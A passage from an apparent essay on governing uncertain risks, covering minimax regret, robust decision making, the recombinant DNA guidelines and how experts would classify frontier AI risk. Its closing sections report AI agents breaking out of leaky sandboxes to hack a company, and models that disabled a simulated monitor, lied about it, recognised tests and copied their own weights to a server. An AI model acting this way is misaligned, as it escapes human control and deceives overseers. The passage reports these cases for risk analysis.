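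Suppose the agency considers only routine treatment and precaution. If the solvent is harmful, routine treatment loses 1,000 and precaution loses 100, so routine treatment has a regret of 900. If the solvent is harmless, precaution has a regret of 20. The agency should therefore choose precaution, and should switch only if precaution's regret in the harmless case exceeds 900.

Minimax regret differs from preparing for the worst case. Suppose precaution reduced the loss from a harmful solvent only from 1,000 to 999 and cost 900 if the solvent was harmless. An agency that looked only at the worst case would choose precaution. Under minimax regret, it would choose routine treatment, because the largest regret from routine treatment is 1, compared with 900 from precaution. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes the worst-case method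 as often too conservative. Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, argues that minimax regret can justify the common view that governments should act on climate change if the losses from inaction are large relative to the cost of policy.

The camps no longer have to agree on p, but they now have a reason to dispute the losses. The factory may say that sealed equipment would force it to close, raising the cost from 20 million to 950 million, enough to reverse the result. The town may reply that 1,000 million is too little for a generation of sick children. Moving the dispute to losses is some progress if accountants can check the factory's costs, but it is less useful if the main question is how sick the children would be, because the agency then needs the toxicologists again.

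Minimax regret is also less neutral than it looks, because with two options and two possible outcomes it always leads to the same choice as minimising expected loss with a probability of one half for each outcome. A sceptic who puts the chance of harm at one in a thousand can fairly object to being treated as if it were one in two. Taken literally, the rule would require precautions against kiwi fruit in case they cause lung cancer, provided the cancers would be worse than going without kiwis. The agency therefore has to exclude counterfeit controversies first, which requires a rough judgement of probability to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to consider.

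Regret also depends on the list of options. Suppose precaution leads to a loss of 250 if the solvent is harmless. The rule then selects monitoring, whose largest regret is 200. A campaign group then proposes closing the factory, which would lead to no loss if the solvent is harmful and a loss of 10,000 if it is harmless. Nobody following the rule would choose closure. But the best available loss if the solvent is harmful is now zero, so the largest regret for monitoring rises to 300 while that for precaution stays at 250, and the rule selects precaution. The group has changed the result by proposing an option it may not even want. Anyone using the rule should therefore settle the list of options before calculating regrets.

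*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to AI as well, using it to choose what share of its computing power a company should commit to safety research before anyone knows how productive that research will be. Among the constant shares Gan tested, committing early had little downside unless the safety research also made the models more capable.

### Policies that do tolerably well across rival models

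Robust decision making, a more elaborate approach, comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for deep uncertainty. They define this as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: which models describe how the important factors interact, which probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes.

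A screening board faces deep uncertainty even if both camps think the matter is closed, because the camps "cannot agree on" a model or probability for the board to use.

Analysts using the method start with several possible policies and have a computer simulate each of them in hundreds or even millions of different futures. They then calculate

regret of policy j in future f = result of the best policy in f − result of j in f,

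and repeat this for each party's way of valuing results. A policy is robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and values. The analysts then search for futures in which a promising policy does badly, revise the policy and test it again. For the solvent, they might find that monitoring fails whenever the laboratory takes more than a month to report, and so propose weekly tests.

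Lempert and colleagues borrow from Savage but don't simply follow his rule of minimising the largest regret. They note that the rule can be too sensitive to very unlikely disasters, that it gives a view held by one person as much weight as a view held by thousands, and that participants can manipulate the result by lying. When they tried their own method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, they found that no fixed policy was robust and that policies that changed in response to new information did better.

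Helgeson describes a more practical application to water planning in southern California. The analysts compared 24 strategies under 16 uncertain conditions, such as population growth and the cost of saving water. They began with the strategy that looked best under the state's official forecasts and simulated it in 500 futures. Most of its failures happened either when the population grew fast and water ran short, or when demand grew slowly and the region had paid for supplies it didn't need. Officials could then discuss those two dangers without first agreeing on a forecast for all 16 conditions.

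*Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), calls this agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions. The parties test the options under many conditions and look for one that they can all support, possibly for different reasons. Insisting on a shared forecast first can cause deadlock, and the forecast may be wrong anyway. The paper cites a survey in which economists gave a range each year that they were 90 per cent confident would contain American economic growth. Between 1993 and 2010, growth fell outside the range in six years out of eighteen, about three times as often as that confidence level implies.

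The parties still have to agree on what counts as doing tolerably well. One measure is how many dollars more an option costs a camp than its favourite option would. In the solvent example, that difference is at most 19.1 million dollars for precaution and 28 million for monitoring, so precaution looks more robust. Monitoring looks better if the costs are compared as ratios, because it costs neither camp more than about 5 times as much as their favourite, while precaution costs the sceptic 20 times as much. Lempert and colleagues allow both measures, since missing the best result by 100 dollars matters more when the best result is 200 dollars than when it is a million. An agency should choose the measure before it sees which option the measure favours.

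The method is harder to use when people disagree about what the problem is. Some residents may see the solvent as a health problem, while others may question whether a company should be allowed to use their river at all. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, address this kind of dispute with a simple model of a lake. They argue that the usual quantitative tools, which suit decisions with a single framing, work poorly when the framing is contested. For a risk that is ambiguous in the IRGC's sense, simulations can show people what each policy would lead to under their own priorities, but they can't replace a discussion of whose priorities should count.

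### Keeping expert advice plural

These methods work only if the experts' disagreement reaches decision-makers, and expert committees often remove it first. Stirling, who helped Renn develop the four screening questions, argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that advisers should present several reasonable interpretations and state the assumptions behind each. Optimistic and pessimistic readings would then stay separate, and ministers would have to take responsibility for choosing between them.

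His best evidence is a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of them reported little or no uncertainty, yet results across the 63 differed by many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would not have known how much the answer depended on who did it.

If the agency used a single agreed estimate of 3 per cent for the solvent, it would choose monitoring, although neither camp believes that estimate. With plural advice, the minister would learn that routine treatment is best on the sceptic's assumptions and precaution is best on the pessimist's, and that the best option changes at estimates of 0.7 and 7 per cent. The minister might still choose monitoring, but would know that it was a compromise and not a scientific finding.

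Officials often doubt that politicians can use such advice. In 1999, Stirling and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked the options for genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, welcomed them. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, publishes its members' differing recommendations and reasons, and still reaches a decision.

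Plural advice has a drawback that Stirling says little about. Reporting every view as reasonable invites people to manufacture more of them. Tobacco companies, for example, would have welcomed an official report that gave their scientists a chapter. A board therefore still needs the tests for genuine disputes. Stirling concedes that his approach does not free advice from power or group pressure. In 2003, he sat on a British review of genetically modified crops that openly reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views. He thinks this helped supporters and critics work together, but the minutes also record covert attempts to damage his career.

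### Who chooses the scenarios

In robust decision making, the parties argue about which futures to include instead of about one forecast. Suppose the factory persuades the analysts to consider only probabilities of harm below 0.7 per cent. Routine treatment is then best in every scenario. If the town instead persuades them to consider only probabilities above 7 per cent, precaution is best in every scenario. Either result would look robust, but it would follow from the view of whoever had set the range.

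Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no available information refutes it, and would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid surprises, but it tends to favor pessimists, since a disaster that has never happened can be hard to refute. Analysts also can't include every imaginable future, because no policy does well in all of them. Lempert and colleagues accept that choosing a policy means treating some futures as unimportant, and they want decision-makers to know which ones.

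In Gan's model, one way of funding safety research comes within a percentage point of the best tested alternative whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 or 75 per cent. People who disagree about which figure is right could therefore support the same policy. The comparison does not include a chance of 0.1 per cent, so it doesn't show whether someone with that estimate could support the policy too.

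Helgeson points to other choices that can bias the result. Experts set the upper and lower limits for each uncertain factor, and analysts often build the scenarios around the failures of one policy, which makes a fair comparison with the alternatives harder. Analysts can reduce this bias by repeating the exercise with scenarios built around a different policy's failures. A board could also let each camp add futures in which the other camp's preferred policy fails. The factory's side would then have to explain what happens if the laboratory misses a slow poison, and the town's side would have to explain what happens if the factory closes over a harmless solvent.

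This makes the first-order dispute more specific and easier for outsiders to inspect, though it doesn't settle it. That is probably better than letting an agency prepare for whatever is in the news. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments use robust decision making, and warns that without such a method they may plan for a "narrow or biased range of possible futures".

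### Hazards that allow no reversible trial

Monitoring is a good compromise only if the agency can detect harm in time and undo it. The loss of 300 for a harmful solvent applies only if it can. If the laboratory always notices too late, a harmful solvent causes a loss of 1,000 under monitoring, the same as under routine treatment. The pessimist's expected loss from monitoring then rises from 64 to 204, slightly more than the 200 from routine treatment, because the tests also cost money. The sceptic's rises only from 5.3 to 6, so the sceptic will keep offering monitoring as a fair compromise after it has become worthless to the pessimist.

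Renn's worst-case analysis could show in advance whether monitoring would work, but experts may disagree about that too. A river may carry the solvent away within days of the last discharge, while groundwater may hold it for decades.

Some trials can be reversed legally but are hard to reverse in practice. Once a factory has hired staff and customers have redesigned their products around the solvent, withdrawing the permit becomes expensive and unpopular. Stirling gives light-water reactors and the QWERTY keyboard as examples of technologies that crowded out their alternatives. Lempert and colleagues also warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to postpone a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. An expiry date on the permit helps with both problems because the trial ends unless the factory's owner makes the case for continuing, so the agency doesn't have to make an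 unpopular decision to stop it.

In other cases, the trial itself is dangerous. The Manhattan Project scientists could not have tested for an uncontrollable chain reaction by setting one off and then reversing it. Gan's model of advanced AI makes a similar distinction between risk that builds up each month an AI system of a given capability is in use and risk that comes from each increase in capability, because training a stronger system is itself dangerous. In this model, going more slowly adds months of exposure and doesn't remove the danger of the next increase. It can still help, but only by giving safety researchers more time to learn first. Gan also treats a loss of human control over AI as permanent, so nobody could correct the policy afterwards.

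Without a reversible option, the agency must again choose between routine treatment and precaution. More severe harm can make agreement easier. If a harmful solvent would cost 100,000 million dollars instead of 1,000 million, with the other figures unchanged, the break-even probability would fall from about 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Even the sceptic, who puts the probability of harm at 0.1 per cent, should then choose precaution. But holding back such a dangerous technology may also mean giving up large benefits. If precaution cost 20,000 million in the harmless case, the break-even probability would be about 17 per cent, and the two camps would again want different procedures.

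## Provisional classes and how hazards have moved between them

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, sorted experiments with recombinant DNA into levels of risk before their dangers were known. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, often so that they can grow it inside a bacterium. They first reported the technique in 1972, and nobody knew whether it could create a new disease.

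The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object that genes from a tumour virus could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other researchers asked scientists everywhere to hold back certain experiments until they understood the hazards better or could contain them.

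### The ranking at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. Berg drew up the guest list, and almost everyone on it was a molecular biologist. Three panels were to bring proposals on different kinds of DNA, but the virus panel misunderstood its deadline and wrote its draft the night before the conference opened. The organisers wrote a single statement on the last night, and the participants approved it at lunchtime the next day.

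The final version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk and a group of experiments that were not to be done yet.

| Level | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into weakened bacteria | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
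| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into weakened bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside |
| High | Making a highly virulent human germ resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste |
| Deferred | Copying the genes for toxins | None judged adequate |

The organisers had no accident record, so they reasoned by analogy. If two species of bacteria already swap genes, a laboratory swap probably adds little danger. DNA from a warm-blooded animal is more likely than DNA from a frog to carry an undetected virus that can infect people. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they called the rankings "interim assignments" that others would have to revise upward or downward.

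These levels rank experiments by how strictly to contain them, whereas Renn's governance classes describe what people know about a risk. In effect, the conference treated the whole field as an uncertain risk and then graded the precautions within it.

Objections came from both sides. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wanted the pause to end without categorical restrictions. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would harden into law. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, refused to support a statement whose final wording he hadn't seen. All three voted against the statement, as did one or two others. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, thought his own panel too lax and wrote a minority report alone. He wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the panel unanimously accepted that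 such experiments needed weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories.

Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, objected to the guest list. It argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this research wisely by themselves, and it wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the group's letter.

The most telling challenge came from Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections. He asked one panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled germs that can cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the *E. coli* strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria. So the conference had some of the evidence for a lower ranking, but few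 people there were qualified to judge it.

### Rules that nobody could revise

NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. The committee finished its own version in December 1975. Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH that year, describes this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He issued the guidelines in June 1976, after a public hearing.

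Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a combination of laboratory and host organism. Laboratories ranged from P1, much like any hospital's, to P4, where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Host organisms ranged from EK1, the ordinary K-12 strain, to EK3, strains that researchers had weakened and tested so that they would be very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH conceded in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

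NIH promised to keep the guidelines under continuous review but set no procedure for changing them. By Fredrickson's account, they clearly needed revision within six months but hardly changed for two and a half years. In June 1977, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA couldn't turn it into a dangerous germ. New rules took effect in January 1979, after another year and a half of hearings, drafts and legal review.

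The new rules exempted the experiments that seemed safest and lowered the containment level for most others. Under the rules, anyone could propose further changes. NIH published each proposal for comment, the committee voted on it in public, and an official decided. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), it relaxed the laboratory requirements for some of the work with K-12, which about 80 per cent of all studies used.

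The evidence behind the first relaxation was thinner than this sequence suggests. NIH did not finish its plan for a programme of risk experiments until September 1979, nine months after the relaxed rules took effect. At Falmouth the experts mostly combined old findings with recent ones. Fredrickson thinks that specialists in infection should have been consulted on the 1976 rules from the start. The level fell partly because different people were judging the evidence.

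Some people's change of mind is good evidence in itself, because it is hard to dismiss them as having always wanted fewer rules. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded to the 1974 appeal with a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions. By 1977, he regarded experiments with K-12 as harmless and wanted easier rules for them (Curtiss 1977). Berg had also changed his mind by then. But agreement was never complete, and at the end of 1979 a member of the committee still objected that supposedly disabled bacteria had survived in people better than anyone had predicted.

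Experience also supported the relaxation. Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. By the rule of thumb for a clean safety record, a million harmless clones put the chance of harm per clone below about three in a million, provided that somebody would have noticed the harm. This figure applies only to the kinds of experiment that people had done, so it is weak evidence about the ones NIH had banned.

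### The price of starting high

According to *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977), companies couldn't do some experiments with *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that make many antibiotics, because the guidelines called for P4 facilities that did not exist. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the conference and the committee together set research back by two or three years at most. He blames this delay more on the lack of a revision procedure than on the strictness of the first rules, because any proposal to change the rules could look like a breach of them.

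The delay also slowed the research that could have shown whether the rules were necessary. The scientists at Asilomar knew that some of the experiments they were restricting would answer their questions. In 1977 a plaintiff sued to stop a safety study in which two NIH researchers wanted to put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and see whether mice exposed to the bacteria became infected. In March 1978 a court refused to block the study.

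An agency that treats a risk as too dangerous to study gets no new data about it. A class that is too strict can therefore prevent its own correction, just as the "simple" class can.

The conference's caution looks excessive in hindsight, but Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge it by the absence of later disasters. This is right about the participants, who could not have known the outcome. It is less useful to someone designing the next set of rules, who needs to know how often such alarms prove false, which one case can't establish, and how much harm the false ones do.

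In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research, largely under NIH's rules with a few additions. Cambridge thus held the kind of deliberation that Renn prescribes for an ambiguous risk while NIH went on treating the same research as an uncertain one, and neither had to wait for the other to settle on a class.

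### What European law requires in doubt

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs laboratories and factories that use genetically modified micro-organisms in containment. It divides their work into four classes, from "no or negligible risk" in class 1 to "high risk" in class 4, each with a matching level of containment. Under Article 4(4), if there is doubt about the right class, "the more stringent protective measures shall be applied" unless the national authority agrees that "there is sufficient evidence to justify the application of less stringent measures".

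Suppose a company's biologists disagree about whether work with a modified virus belongs in class 2 or class 3. Under the rule, they use the class 3 measures, such as an isolated laboratory with filtered exhaust air, without having to settle the disagreement first. If the company finds this too expensive, it can pay for tests and take the results to the authority. Delay costs the company money, and the company is best able to produce the missing data. In the drinking-water case, by contrast, delay benefited the manufacturer.

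The company assigns the class, but the authority checks it and can change it. The authority can also stop the work while it waits for more information, and work in class 3 or 4 can't begin without its written consent. The company has to review its assessment periodically, and immediately if the class is no longer correct or new knowledge casts doubt on it. The company can't keep the class secret, so outsiders who might want to challenge it can at least see it.

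A screening board could copy only part of this, because favouring the stricter class works only when the classes can be ranked by strictness. Precaution is usually stricter than expert consensus-seeking, so a board unsure whether a risk is complex or uncertain could start with "uncertain". But public deliberation is neither stricter nor laxer than a meta-analysis, so the rule doesn't help a board that can't tell whether a dispute is about evidence or values. That board would do better to start both procedures, as happened in Cambridge.

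The directive also doesn't define doubt. That matters little when a company and an authority are discussing one virus, but it would matter in a public controversy, where people can manufacture doubt to get the procedure they want. A rule that puts hazards in a high class by default also needs a practical way to move them down. The directive exempts micro-organisms on a list of types that have proved safe, but the list was empty when the EU adopted the text.

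### Asbestos, nuclear energy and the date on a class

Hazards can keep moving between classes for decades. WRR gives the example of asbestos, which was first an uncertain risk, then a complex one, and is now a simple one with clear policies. The history fits this outline. British factory inspectors reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898, a government study confirmed that it scarred workers' lungs in 1930, and Richard Doll linked it to lung cancer in 1955. In 1960, researchers in South Africa connected it with mesothelioma, a rare cancer that can appear decades after exposure. By the time the EU's general ban took effect in 2005, the risk was simple and intolerable, like that of the leaking gas heater.

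This sequence describes what people knew about asbestos, not what they did about it. Early in the twentieth century, when the risk was uncertain in Renn's sense, factories mostly treated asbestos as an ordinary material. Precaution would have been most useful then, since workers were already breathing the dust and many of the deaths came much later.

Nuclear energy moved in the opposite direction. WRR says that governments first treated its hazards as simple and complex. The risks became uncertain and ambiguous when more people joined the discussion and asked about storing waste for very long periods and about the spread of nuclear weapons. Engineers still understood how reactors worked, but these were new questions. Dutch flood risk has moved in the same direction as nuclear energy. Engineers long treated it as simple, but climate change has made it uncertain, and plans to set aside land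 for emergency flooding have made it partly ambiguous.

WRR concludes that any classification "comes with a time index". A statement that asbestos is an uncertain risk was true at one date and false at another, so the date belongs to the statement. The earlier formula, in which a rule f turns the state of knowledge K into a class, can be extended to show this:

class at time t = fₜ(Kₜ, Qₜ),

where Q stands for the questions people are asking about the hazard. Asbestos changed class because K changed, and nuclear energy did so mainly because Q changed. An agency that reviews only the scientific literature will notice the first kind of change and may miss the second.

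The rule f can change too. In *Some foundational issues related to risk governance and different types of risks*, Aven and Renn (2020) re-examine how to interpret the four classes and suggest a modified classification system. WRR and Renn already define "ambiguous" differently, so an agency should record the date and the definition it used to keep later readers from mistaking a change in definition for a change in the risk.

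### Are movable classes any use?

WRR still found the four classes useful, but De Vries, Verhoeven and Boeckhout (2011) argue in *Taming uncertainty* that the classifications are unreliable guides for policymakers because risks may move between categories. They see this as a sign of a deeper problem, which is that the relation between uncertainty and risk keeps changing.

They prefer WRR's approach, which starts from the idea that a risk becomes something people can discuss only after someone has done organised work. Smokers were already dying of lung cancer, but nobody could manage the risk of smoking until researchers had compared their death rates with those of non-smokers. Policymakers therefore begin by asking whether there is reason to suspect serious harm. They then find out how far research can turn the suspicion into a measurable risk and how much uncertainty remains, weigh the dangers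 against the benefits, and decide what to do. They may have to return to an earlier step at any point.

One reply to this complaint is that the White Paper allows risks to be re-sorted as new data come in. The history of recombinant DNA is a reason for caution about relying on that provision. NIH also promised revision, but permission to revise a class achieves little if nobody has the responsibility, procedure or evidence to do it.

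A class that may change can still be a reliable guide if it is dated. It becomes unreliable when people act on an outdated class, or when they use a current one for a decision whose effects will outlast it. The second problem is harder to solve. Governments approved nuclear plants as a simple or complex risk, and the plants left waste that remained dangerous after the class had changed. Reclassifying the risk could not remove the waste. A class that might last five years is a reasonable basis for a five-year permit but a poor one for creating waste that somebody must guard for thousands of years.

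WRR's cycle has the same difficulty, because its users must judge how much uncertainty remains before they choose between ordinary prevention and precaution. That choice is close to the one between "complex" and "uncertain". The cycle's advantage is that it makes returning to an earlier step routine, whereas people can easily treat a label as final.

### Making a provisional class work

A provisional class needs a review date because doing nothing always benefits whoever prefers the current class. The review must also have a procedure and a person responsible for it, as NIH's did after 1978. If reviews are very frequent, however, companies can't plan, and lobbyists get another chance to influence the decision at every meeting. Fredrickson regretted that the 1976 guidelines gave officials no discretion over minor changes. An agency could let its staff make minor changes and keep the full procedure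 for changes of class.

A provisional assignment should also state in advance what evidence would raise or lower the class. The Asilomar statement did this in places. For instance, laboratories could do certain experiments with virus DNA at the moderate level, and at the low level once safer host organisms became available. But Berg and colleagues gave hardly any conditions for moving an experiment up, although they said that their assignments might need raising. Nearly all the later movement was downward. That was probably correct for K-12, but the researchers who wanted lower levels had laboratories and data to make their case, while residents who might have wanted higher ones had neither. If an agency writes down the warning signs beforehand, residents don't have to produce the evidence themselves. For ambiguity, the relevant sign would be a new question or a newly affected group, not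 a laboratory result.

Somebody has to be paid to look for these signs. Berg and colleagues noticed that whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab was fundamental to the risk, and that molecular biologists generally didn't study it. NIH eventually paid for such studies, although it also funded the research it was overseeing. Walters thinks this arrangement worked reasonably well but sees good theoretical reasons to separate funding from oversight. WRR suggests that a permit for a suspect new technology should oblige its holder to investigate the uncertainties. The holder would bring money and expertise but has little reason to search hard, so the agency should choose the tests and receive the results directly.

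Both strict and lenient classes need protection against lock-in. A strict class can block the research that would correct it, so an agency can allow otherwise prohibited safety studies under the best containment available. To keep a lenient class from becoming permanent, the agency can make permits expire on the review date. European authorities can already limit how long contained work may continue. Expiry is worthwhile only where people can actually stop the activity, which is why reversibility counted so heavily in the earlier calculations.

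For the chemicals in the drinking water, an entry in the agency's register might read: "This risk is classed as complex, under Renn's 2005 definition, from June 2027 to June 2029. It moves to the uncertain class if the toxicologists' estimates still differ by more than a factor of 100, or immediately if the mixture is found in a second aquifer. It moves to the simple class if three independent laboratories agree on a safe dose and the residents' survey finds no objections on principle. The manufacturer pays for the tests, and the agency chooses the laboratories. The discharge permit expires when this classification ends."

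## How optimists, pessimists and others would sort frontier AI

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could endanger humanity, while LeCun isn't worried about that "at all" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A screening board that had to write a register entry for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, therefore couldn't settle the class by asking the most eminent experts.

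The experts disagree most about loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In the worst scenarios, humanity goes extinct.

Writers on frontier AI risk seldom use Renn's four classes, so the class each camp would choose has to be inferred from what its members say about causes, how confident they are, and what they want governments and companies to do.

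### Firm pessimists

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like present methods.

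The argument starts from how companies make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, so nobody chooses its goals directly or can inspect them afterwards. Training a system towards one goal can also give it a different one. People evolved a taste for sugar because it contains energy, then invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence would pursue its own odd goals using the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would win any conflict over them. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they normally do, because nobody would survive it.

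Yudkowsky and Soares are sure of the outcome but not of the date. They compare it to an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt although nobody can predict where each molecule will go. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Yudkowsky's p(doom), his estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, at almost 100 per cent. The title of the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, however, and they still hope that governments will stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

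If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, frontier AI comes close to a simple risk in Renn's scheme. They insist that nobody understands what goes on inside these systems, but they think this ignorance makes disaster more likely, since a machine that nobody understands is very unlikely to end up with goals that match people's. They also assume that almost everyone would rather not die. The risk then resembles that of a gas heater that leaks carbon monoxide, which is intolerable and is dealt with by taking the product off the market. They call for an international treaty that would halt the development of more powerful AI, put even small clusters of advanced chips under supervision, and let governments destroy illegal data centres as a last resort.

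But nobody has built a superintelligence, so the pessimists' case rests on reasoning and analogy. A board can't check it against a record, as it could with doctors' counts of deaths from carbon monoxide. Such checks make routine treatment of car accidents reliable.

### Firm optimists

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human help. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

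LeCun gave more of his reasons at an event in Seoul later in October, reported in Korean by Park (2026) in *Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction*. He said that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces existing knowledge. He argued that AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear, and that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He therefore opposes slowing AI development. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his probability of catastrophe as 0 per cent.

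The comparison with jets suggests that LeCun would class loss of control as a simple risk, or at most a complex one. Aircraft are complicated, but engineers know how they fail, and regulators control the danger with standards and inspections. LeCun appears to find the danger of extinction acceptable, in the IRGC's sense that nobody needs to reduce it further. Rogue agents would be tolerable once companies secured their test environments.

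LeCun's case depends heavily on gradual change. The limits of present AI are weak evidence about later systems, and LeCun wants robots to run on a completely new kind of AI that predicts what to do next and can act in ways nobody trained it to. Such machines have no safety record. But if they arrive step by step, engineers can find and fix small failures, as they did with aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems will still hold for one that is smarter than its makers. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether engineers can learn enough from survivable failures.

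Some sceptics wouldn't assign a class. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), the machine learning pioneer calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing it but thinks it does harm as the dominant topic. A board that agreed with him would drop the case during pre-assessment, as it would for a link between kiwi fruit and lung cancer. But Hinton and Bengio are qualified and still arguing, so the board could hardly treat the controversy as counterfeit.

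### Ordinary technology and ordinary institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society without escaping human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and deciding to use them. Because each stage has its own speed limit, they expect the large effects on society to take decades. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

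They describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. Their view is harder to classify than it looks, because a median gives little information about unlikely disasters. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent could expect the same median outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophic risks. Renn also recommends resilience for uncertain risks, but he pairs it with precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic precautions, which they think would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their hope that research will reduce the uncertainty fits the complex class better than the uncertain one. Judging by these remedies, they seem to place loss of control somewhere between complex and uncertain, and to regard it as tolerable if societies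 prepare.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also explain why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give more weight to fast progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests with newer models, partly to get early warning if they are wrong.

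In effect, this is a provisional class with a condition for changing it. Meanwhile, they favour many defences at once. Alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is only one of them, and they consider resilience the most neglected.

### An assessment without a verdict

More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, helped to write or guide the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.). The report says that AI could escape control only if a system had the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three.

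Laboratory experiments have produced early signs of the first two. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. In one study, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to a new server. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

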